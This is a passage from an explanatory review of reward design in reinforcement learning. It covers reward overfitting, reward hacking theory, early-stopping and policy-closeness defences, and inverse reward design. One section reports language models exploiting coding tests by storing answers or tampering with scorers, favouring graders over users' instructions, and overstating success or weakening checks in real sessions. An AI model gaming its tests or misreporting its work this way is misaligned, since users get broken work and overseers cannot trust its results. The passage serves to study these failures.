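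Which of two rewards worked better in one context barely predicted which would work better in another. The reward rankings under PPO and A2C were the most alike, as one might expect from two similar methods. But the rankings under DDQN and Q-learning were unrelated, even though those methods are also similar.

In 1,000 further trials of the reward −1, −1, −1, 0.1, agents trained with a discount factor of 0.8 were free of hunger on about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps, compared with about 13,000 for a factor of 0.99. The best reward also changed with the discount factor. At 0.99, the reward that had done best at that factor kept agents fed for about 98,000 steps, while the one that had done best at 0.5 kept them fed for about 60,000. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was 0, 0, 1, 1, which is the metric with no added guidance.

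Factors other than overfitting also push the correlations toward zero. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so some of the 5,196 rewards may describe the right task at one discount factor and the wrong one at another. Changing the learning rate does not change which policy is best, yet it gave an equally low correlation. The rankings are also quite noisy because each reward was tested in ten trials. The comparisons of algorithms used only 107 rewards, so chance alone can move τ by about 0.13 in either direction. These comparisons therefore rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

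Chance also inflates the most striking cases, because Booth and colleagues picked them for being extreme. In the first ten trials, the reward −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new trials the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference shrank by almost half but was still large.

### What thirty people wrote in an hour

Booth and colleagues examined whether the rewards designed by the study's 30 participants described the right task and worked with other algorithms.

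For the first part, the grid is small enough that they could compute the best policy for each participant's reward and discount factor, as Jueng did in the classroom, instead of relying on a trained agent. They compared how well fed the agent was under that policy and under the best policy for the plain metric, for each of the 12 ways of placing food and water in the corners. They counted a reward as valid only if the two results matched in all 12.

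By this standard, 53% of the participants submitted a reward for the wrong task. Most of these rewards were wrong only in some layouts. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners with the shortest route between them, but only 14 were valid when food and water were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward function gave the agent −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of these, and 1 when it was neither. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns a little under 0.5 per step. In the 4 × 4 grid, the food can be three to nine steps from the water. At three steps, the agent has a 73% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again, and by a rough calculation its trips earn about 0.62 per step. At nine steps, the chance falls to 39% and the trips earn about 0.38 per step. The best policy is therefore to go and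 eat when the food is three steps away, but to stay at the water when it is nine steps away. If the participant had tested the reward only on layouts where the food was close, they would not have seen this problem.

Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to the participants' habit of scoring each situation by how good it is, even though the algorithm adds the scores up. A reward of 0.5 for having drunk enough seems modest next to 1 for having eaten as well, but the agent can collect the 0.5 at almost every step without going anywhere, while it must walk a long way to get the 1. Knox and Stone found the same habit in 2015 among people with no training in the field.

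Rewards that help an agent learn don't always match how good each situation is. Singh, Lewis and Barto, who devised the task in 2009, found that the best reward for a version without a time limit gave the agent 1.0 for being fed but thirsty and only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, even though the second situation is better.

The second part of the study examined overfitting among 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice was valid at least in the easiest layouts. Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C, with standard settings, on every reward each person had tried. They counted a final reward as overfitted if one of the same person's discarded rewards clearly beat it with at least one of the three algorithms. By this definition, 15 of the 22 participants (68%) submitted overfitted rewards. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with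 DDQN and submitted −5, 15, 5, 100, which scored 1,031.

This test is looser than the formal definition. It does not check that the final reward was better in the participant's own context, and doing worse with just one of three algorithms is enough to fail. The threshold was 20,000 steps out of a million, a difference that a few lucky trials might produce. So the 68% shows that people often finished with a reward that worked less well for some other algorithm than one they had discarded, but it is weaker evidence that they had tuned the final reward to their own algorithm.

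Participants also had little reason to care about other algorithms, because they could earn a $10 bonus if the agent trained with their own reward, algorithm and settings came in the top ten. Almost all (97%) added guidance, although every algorithm on offer could learn the task from the plain metric.

### Does this hold outside a small grid?

All of these results come from one artificial task, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in others. The task's simplicity probably makes some mistakes less likely. Its reward has only four numbers, and none depends on location, which leaves little room for shaping. A driving reward with a dozen weighted terms offers many more ways to fit one algorithm's peculiarities. On the other hand, a grid with 200-step runs and a 10% chance of thirst may be unusually sensitive to the discount factor, and results from it can't show how unrelated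 the rankings would be for a real robot.

The time limit also matters, because an hour allows only a handful of training sessions. Seven of the participants were undergraduates, and a professional team would probably notice an agent that never eats. More time would help with errors of that kind, but it may not help with overfitting, since each further adjustment in the same context is another chance to fit the reward to that context. In the survey of practitioners, who described rewards from their own projects, 13 of the 24 had changed a reward because performance had stopped improving, and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason.

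The tokamak experiments include one comparison on a much larger problem. The tighter thresholds that helped with a simple plasma shape worsened control of the snowflake shape, although the physicists' priorities had not changed.

### Comparing algorithms and reusing rewards

Even modest overfitting undermines the way researchers usually compare algorithms. Suppose a team develops a new algorithm, adjusts the reward until the algorithm learns well, and then runs an older algorithm on the same reward. If the older one does worse, that may be because nobody adjusted the reward for it. The same problem arises when researchers remove one component of an algorithm to test whether it helps. Performance may fall because the component is useful, or because the team tuned the reward with that component in place.

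Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards. One is part of the task, stays the same for everyone and is used to score results. The other is a hyperparameter that each algorithm's users may tune as they like. This matches Knox's distinction between a task's discount factor and an algorithm's. Tuning the reward separately for each algorithm takes more computing time, and a fair comparison has to give each algorithm the same amount of tuning. The same difficulty affects methods that automate the search for a reward. Many of them fix the reward before optimising the rest of the system around it, and Booth and colleagues suspect that searching for both together would work better.

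Reusing published rewards is common. In the survey, 15 of the 24 practitioners said that their latest reward had started from someone else's. A published reward is usually a single formula that adds together the terms that define the task and the terms that guide learning. If the original designers kept the two apart, a new user with the same goal can keep the task terms and retune or drop the guidance. Otherwise, the user has to work out which numbers express what the designers wanted and which only helped one algorithm to learn. For the delivery robot, the 10 for a delivery and the −5 for a collision describe the job, even if the values are poor. The 0.2 per metre is part of the training method, so an engineer who switches to another algorithm or raises the discount factor has to test it again.

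## What stronger optimisation does to a flawed reward

Suppose the delivery robot's reward gives 1 for each parcel delivered and, by mistake, 1 for each parcel the robot scans in the storeroom. A delivery takes ten minutes and a scan takes five. Before training, the robot wastes most of each hour. As it learns to waste less, it delivers more and scans more. By the time it fills the hour, it might make four deliveries and four scans, for a reward of 8, and an observer would conclude that the reward works because deliveries have increased.

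From then on, the robot can increase its reward only by trading one activity for the other. Giving up a delivery frees time for two scans, which raises the reward by 1, so the best policy makes twelve scans an hour and delivers nothing. The flaw was there from the start, but it did no harm while the robot could still increase its reward by wasting less time. A weak learner that never got past four deliveries and four scans an hour would never have exposed it. With an overfitted reward, a new algorithm may fail to find the best policy, whereas here a better algorithm finds it and stops delivering parcels.

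### Nine flawed rewards and larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether this happens in larger tasks. For four simulators, they wrote pairs of rewards, each made up of a *true reward*, which stands for what the designers want, and a flawed proxy. They trained each policy on the proxy and scored it on both rewards.

Pan and colleagues' proxies contain three kinds of error. A *misweighted* proxy counts the right outcomes but gives one the wrong importance. An *ontological* error substitutes the wrong measure for an outcome, such as average speed for short commutes. A *scope* error measures too narrow an area, as when a city monitors speed only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. People can look for these errors by reading the reward, as in the driving audit, but Pan and colleagues wanted to know what an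 optimiser would do with them.

They varied the learner's power mainly through the size of its neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
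| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalty for health costs too small | Misweighting | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No |
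| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it dropped sharply at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In the traffic simulator, the policy controls a few self-driving cars among many human drivers, and some cars have to merge onto a highway from a side road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and left them there. If twenty cars doing 27 metres per second become nineteen doing 30 and one standing still, the average speed rises to 28.5, even though the passengers in the stationary car never arrive.

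Pan and colleagues show the size of these drops only in graphs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later reported figures for a similar merging task in *Correlated Proxies*, using average speed as the proxy reward. The policy trained on the proxy had a true reward of −57,380, about 25 times worse than the roughly −2,280 for cars that imitated human drivers.

Pan and colleagues also varied factors other than network size, because a larger network is not always a more capable learner. Finer control over acceleration left the traffic proxy roughly constant and lowered the true reward. More random testing for infection, which gives the pandemic policy better information, also lowered the true reward slightly. The table lists the video game reward that puts too little weight on smooth movement as harmless, and larger networks did no damage with it, but longer training first raised the true reward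 and then lowered it.

More power did not always hurt. The game is Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. With a penalty for shooting, larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. (Some policies did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.)

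The blood glucose case depends on a choice that many people would dispute. Pan and colleagues took the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin would have paid for itself only by preventing at least one visit per 4,200 units, which it did not do. A patient who can afford the insulin would call the lower risk a success. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles in the same kind of simulator, with health as the true goal and saving money on insulin as the flawed proxy.

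Checking a proxy against the true reward early in training would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 runs each of a policy from the first 1% of training and the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower for the later policy but still clearly positive, even in some cases where the true reward had fallen. The proxy can therefore correlate with the true reward across a policy's runs even as training makes behaviour worse in all of them.

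### When a pair of rewards is hackable

The experiments leave open whether a careful designer could write a proxy that no amount of optimisation would turn against the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* in a given environment, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

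$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy and a true reward are *unhackable* if switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Two policies can still have the same proxy reward when they differ in true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom with 1 each but gives nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner values more. If it rewards only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more to the owner.

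The first proxy looks safe only because the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random whether to clean each room. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Another policy, which cleans the attic nine times in ten and the kitchen every time, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner.

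Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. They proved that, if policies may choose their actions with any probabilities, this holds only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. A proxy that gives every policy the same return provides no signal to learn from. So if the true reward favours some policies over others, any proxy that can guide learning is hackable unless it ranks all policies as the true reward does.

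The reason is that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is how often the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits counting for less. If each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are these weights, policies with equal return lie on a flat surface, and changing the reward function tilts that surface. Where the surfaces for two reward functions cross at an angle, there is a wedge between them in which one return is higher and the other lower than where they cross. Policies that can mix actions in any proportion fill a solid region, so some of them must fall in the wedge, but a finite set of policies is a set of separate points, which can all miss it.

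The theorem also covers the set of all policies within some small distance of the best proxy return, so excluding poor policies does not help. It covers the set of policies that almost always take the same action in each state as well. However, for any finite list of policies with at least two different sets of counts, there is a useful unhackable proxy that is not just a copy of the true reward.

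Skalse and colleagues describe this standard as arguably too strict. A reversal worth a thousandth of a point counts as much as a disastrous one. A reversal also counts if training would never come across it, or if the misranked policy has a low proxy reward and an excellent true reward, even though an optimiser is unlikely to visit such a policy. A hackable proxy therefore carries no guarantee against hacking, but hacking may not occur. Skalse and colleagues conclude that people have to prevent reward hacking by limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

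### Where the true reward starts to fall

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it using the same picture of policies as points. In a finite task, the region of possible points has flat faces and sharp corners. Each reward function is a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

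Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the policy reaches a flat boundary of the set of achievable behaviours and can only move along it. If that movement is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true reward begins to fall while the proxy keeps rising. Each further boundary changes the policy's course again and could have the same effect.

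The storeroom robot follows such a path. With deliveries on the first axis and scans on the second, the proxy's direction is (1, 1) and the true reward's is (1, 0), 45 degrees apart. The sixty-minute limit is the face. The robot moves diagonally from the origin to four deliveries and four scans, then along the face to twelve scans and no deliveries.

Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop. The designers estimate the largest angle θ that could separate the proxy *R* from the true reward, and training stops at the first step for which

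$$\frac{J_R(\pi_{i+1})-J_R(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert$$

Here η is the policy's point in the region, so the left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. While the robot recovers wasted time, this rate is at its maximum of ‖*R*‖. Once the robot starts trading deliveries for scans, the rate falls to 32% of that maximum. This is below the sine of 45 degrees, which is 71%, so the rule stops training at four deliveries.

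Stopping there loses a third of the six deliveries an hour that the best policy for the building makes, because the rule has to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within the angle. In the experiments, the average loss was between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding the fall is essential.

The protection also fails if the designers underestimate the angle. If the robot's designers believed their reward was within 15 degrees of the true reward, the threshold would be 26%, and training would continue until deliveries reached zero. Experts can help to estimate the angle by judging some policies. The rule also requires the policy's visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in a large environment.

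Karwowski and colleagues also estimated how often the fall happens, using small grids, random environments and branching trees. They drew pairs of random reward functions and blended them to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and their stopping rule prevented the fall in all of them. Engineers wouldn't write rewards like these random ones, so the 19.3% is not an estimate for real projects, but it does show that the fall can happen without an elaborate loophole.

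### Staying close to a known policy

In Laidlaw and colleagues' account, designers picture ordinary behaviour, such as people driving to work, and choose a proxy that goes with good results there. A reward is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that some *base policy* visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

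This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Training on that reward gives terrible results, but nobody would call it a proxy. The definition also excludes mediocre results, because a policy that beats the base policy doesn't count as hacking, however far it falls short of the best. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the pair of rewards in either case is hackable.

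In the traffic example, high speed goes with short commutes as long as people drive normally, and people hardly ever park on a slip road for good. The trained policy moved to situations where the correlation no longer held. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the new policy for spending its time in situations that were rare under the base policy. They measure the difference with a quantity called χ² (chi-squared), and prove that

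$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where Δ is the gain over the base policy and σ is the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. Suppose *r* is 0.8, and the new policy spends 10% of its time in situations that used to take up 1%. If the rest of its behaviour keeps its proportions, χ² is about 0.8, and a proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3. If those situations take up half its time, χ² is about 24, and the proxy has to rise by three standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement at all.

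Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, called a KL penalty. It applies to the probabilities of the model's actions, not to the situations those actions lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two in the simulators. These are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher (less negative) is better:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood glucose (thousands) |
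|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the penalty on actions, the pandemic policy did about as well as the base policy, and the glucose policy did slightly worse. A glucose policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the base policy, but over many steps it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. This may be one reason Pan and colleagues had little success detecting bad policies automatically. Their three detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and each did little or no better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

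Even the better penalty recovered only about a tenth of the possible improvement in the pandemic task. The figures also overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use the best penalty strength for each method, which nobody can pick without measuring the true reward. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but the formula needs *r*, which also depends on the true reward. Staying close to a base policy protects only as far as that policy is acceptable, and it preserves any exploitation of the flawed reward that the policy already contains.

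In a conversation with one reply, the reply can be treated as a single action, so the two kinds of closeness are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. They expect the two kinds of closeness to differ again for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

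A KL penalty slows the exploitation of an error without removing it. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes training on human feedback as an exponential tilt, which in the ideal case multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(weight × score). If two answers are equally good and start out equally likely, but the reward model overrates one by a point, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at a weight of 1 and 148 times as likely at a weight of 5. Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI, where a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins. Several versions of ChatGPT then brought up goblins constantly, according to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the research organisation MIRI.

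### Language models that exploit their tests

Developers now train many language models on programming tasks, where the reward often comes from automated tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software. A model can exploit this proxy by storing the expected answers instead of computing them, looking for the answers, or interfering with the scoring program.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported such behaviour in models from several developers in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The models understood what people wanted, since they disavowed the same strategies when METR asked about them. In one test, whose results Rogero reprints, asking a model to behave had little effect: it exploited the scoring in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 80% after a request not to cheat, and 95% after a request to use only methods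 the task's designer probably intended.

Measured rates since then run from zero to well over half, depending on the task and on what counts as an exploit:

- Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 0% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and in 13.9% by DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 also solved 88.5% of the tasks, so high scores did not require cheating.
- *EvilGenie* (2025), by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, tested three commercial coding agents. They wrote test answers directly into their programs on at most 2.1% of clearly worded problems, but on 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones.
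- METR found in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the scoring in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of tasks, by Rogero's account.
- The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark in June 2026. Rogero reports its finding that 63% of the successes had retrieved a known solution.

Whether more capable models cheat more is unsettled. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, though one developer's models were an exception in each. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks with visible tests and kept further tests hidden. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but smaller models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden results. Badly written but honest programs can also produce such gaps, so the smaller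 models' results may partly reflect weaker coding rather than cheating. *EvilGenie* found less hacking among the more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of ability as Pan and colleagues did when they changed the size of a network and kept the reward fixed. A newer language model differs from an older one in its training data, its rewards and its developer's efforts to stop cheating, as well as in ability. Most of the rates also come from evaluations, not training, so they measure a habit that training may have produced. More direct evidence comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's o3 on conflicts between a person's instructions and the grader's preferences. Rogero reports that o3 favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

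*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes a better way to count how often models exploit flawed rewards. Each task contains a known weakness, planted so that software can record with certainty whether a model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies this method to 89 programming tasks. It counts only the planted exploits, so it misses any others that a capable model may find.

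Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

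| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves several of the longest tasks with no data. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It believed, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

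### A correct reward and the wrong lesson

An agent can also behave badly after training on a correct reward. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 only for reaching the right desk, but in the training building the right desk is always the one by the window, so going to the window always earns the full reward. In the next building, the robot still carries every parcel to the window, and most go to the wrong person. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

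Applying the written reward to the bad behaviour distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. The storeroom robot is reward hacking, because its twelve scans an hour earn the highest reward available. The window robot earns almost nothing in the new building, so its reward already scores the behaviour correctly and changing it would not help. Stopping training early would not help either if the policy already heads for the window. The robot needs training in buildings where the right desk is away from the window.

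Rogero classes a medical case as reward hacking, though it fits this description better. Researchers trained a model on labelled chest scans to recognise pneumonia. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, the model learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. As far as the account goes, the labels were right, and the model's own score fell when the hospitals changed.

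Both faults can occur in one system. A language model may learn to cheat during training because the tests are weak, which is a fault in the reward, and may then keep cheating on work that no test will score. Rogero cites an August 2026 Transluce study of coding sessions with real users, in which models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. The study does not establish where the models learned this behaviour, so it cannot show whether better tests in training would have prevented it.

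## Inferring what the expert wanted from rewards and preferences

The methods described so far take the written reward as the definition of the goal. If the penalty for collisions is too small, the learner still optimizes the reward as written. Other methods treat what the expert provides as evidence about the goal and infer which goals would explain it. This evidence can be a demonstration of the task, a description of the result to reach, or a preference between two runs. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider all three easier for an expert to give than a formula. An existing reward function can also serve as evidence.

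### A written reward as evidence

An engineer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) argues that such a reward is good evidence of what the engineer wants in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others. Inverse reward design means inferring the true reward from the written one and the environment the engineer had in mind.

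They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as measured by the true reward:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\Bigl(\beta\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\ \big|\ \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here *w̃* is the list of weights the designer wrote, *w*\* is the true list and *M̃* is the training environment. A run is ξ, and φ(ξ) lists its totals, such as the number of steps on grass. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards, with 0 meaning that they choose at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

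$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The term φ̃ is the average of the totals when the robot follows the written reward in training. *Z̃*(*w*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, and *P*(*w*) is the prior probability of *w*.

Suppose the delivery robot moves outdoors, to a campus with only paths and lawns. Each step has a reward of −1. The path to the next building takes 10 steps and the shortcut across the lawn takes 6. The engineer can either penalise the lawn, which sends the robot along the path, or leave it unpenalised, which sends the robot across the lawn. The true reward for each square of lawn, added to the step reward, is either −2 or 0. If it is −2, the total reward is −10 for the path and −18 for the lawn. If it is 0, the totals are −10 and −6. With β = 0.5, an engineer would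 penalise the lawn 98% of the time in the first case and 12% of the time in the second. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing the penalty raises the probability that the lawn matters to 89%.

The next campus has a pond, and the reward has no term for water. Suppose the true weight of a step in the pond could be −50, 0 or +50. No route on the first campus crossed water, so whichever reward the engineer had written, this weight would have been multiplied by zero. It therefore cancels out of the formula, and the three values stay as likely as they were before. An ordinary learner treats the missing term as a weight of 0, even though the engineer's omission is no evidence that the pond is harmless.

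Being uncertain about the pond does not by itself keep the robot out of it. Let the route through the pond take 6 steps, one of them in the water, and the way round take 10. If the three weights are equally likely, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises its expected reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the run with the best worst case:

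$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w\in\{w_i\}}\ w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

In the worst case, the robot gets −56 going through the pond and −10 going round it, so it goes round. It would do this even if the water were actually worth +50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback with the example of a robot that avoids a giant pot of gold because nobody mentioned gold.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on simulated maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In the two simplest versions, the robot's sensors identified the terrain directly. One version added lava, which was absent from the maps the reward was written for. In the other, the robot had two sets of sensors that agreed in training, but in the test one set registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took the written reward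 literally could head for the lava, while one that used inverse reward design went to the target on which both sets of sensors agreed.

In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The researchers fitted a reward to samples of dirt, grass and target squares. Inverse reward design still reduced the share of runs that touched lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known terrain types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design had a harder inference to make, because it had to find weights for the 50 numbers that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

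No person wrote a reward in the inverse reward design experiments. The researchers drew the rewards at random in the simple versions and fixed them in the harder ones. The formula also treats designers' errors as random deviations from a good choice, but people share some errors. Participants in the Hungry-Thirsty study, for example, tended to score each situation by how good it was. If the resulting reward favours staying at the water, inverse reward design treats it as evidence that the designer wanted the agent to stay there.

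The engineer therefore has to supply a reward that works in the training environment, an accurate description of that environment, and features from which the true reward can be built. The method can then protect against situations the engineer did not consider, but it cannot correct mistakes in how they handled the situations they considered. It also requires a lot of computation, because computing *Z̃*(*w*) exactly means solving a planning problem for every reward the engineer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it, either by sampling some of those rewards or by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations.

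Later methods collect more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets an engineer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them into one posterior. An engineer with three buildings can then get the reward right for each one without finding numbers that suit all three. The calculation assumes that the same true reward underlies all three, but Abel and colleagues' results show that a single true reward does not always exist. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the system ask the designer questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had expected to be the most important next step.

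### Choosing the better of two runs

Experts who cannot write a reward can often still say which of two runs they prefer. In *preference-based* reward learning, an expert compares pairs of short clips, and a reward model learns to give the preferred clip a higher return. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, and developers of chatbots apply it to pairs of written answers. If the reward model gives the clips returns *G*₁ and *G*₂, the predicted probability that the expert prefers the first is

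$$P(1\succ2)=\frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

With returns of 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the expert picks the first clip is 88%. Training uses the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the expert's actual choice. If the expert picks the first clip, the loss is 0.13. If they pick the second, it is 2.13, and training shifts the two returns strongly toward the opposite order.

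The formula assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, and that their mistakes depend only on the difference between the sums, so they almost never err when the difference is large. It also assumes that all the answers reflect one hidden reward. If two managers disagree about speed and breakages, pooling their answers gives a compromise that neither chose.

The assumption about sums fails in ordinary cases. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 for every step until it arrives. One clip shows it taking two steps toward the desk, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both sums are −2, so the formula predicts an even split between them, but nearly everyone would prefer the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) presents a similar pair of clips and an alternative model based on *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls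 short of the best possible decisions. The steps toward the desk have zero regret. Each step away has a regret of 2, one for the step and one for the extra step needed to come back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first clip.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) finds that the regret model describes people's preferences better than a model based on the sum of rewards. It also proves that, with unlimited preference data from people who follow the regret model, the learned reward identifies the best policies. The same guarantee fails for the sum-based model in several common settings.

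The wrong model of how people judge clips can also make the learned reward fail in a new environment. If people judge by regret but the software assumes they compare sums of reward, it learns a reward close to 0 for each step toward the desk and −2 for each step away. This reward works in the building where the expert compared the clips, but it can send the robot the wrong way in a building with the desk at the other end of the corridor. The true reward of −1 per step would work in both buildings.

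Most researchers still use sums of rewards because they make learning a reward simpler. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses training and interfaces to bring people's answers closer to whichever model the software uses, rather than changing the model to fit people. This may make the answers easier to learn from, but experts then have to judge in a way that suits the software.

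The expert has to compare many pairs of clips, varied enough to cover what matters. If no pair shows a robot carrying glassware over a bump, the answers contain no information about glassware. A reward learned alongside one policy can also fail to train a new policy from scratch, so learning a reward instead of writing it by hand does not guarantee that it will work in another learning context.

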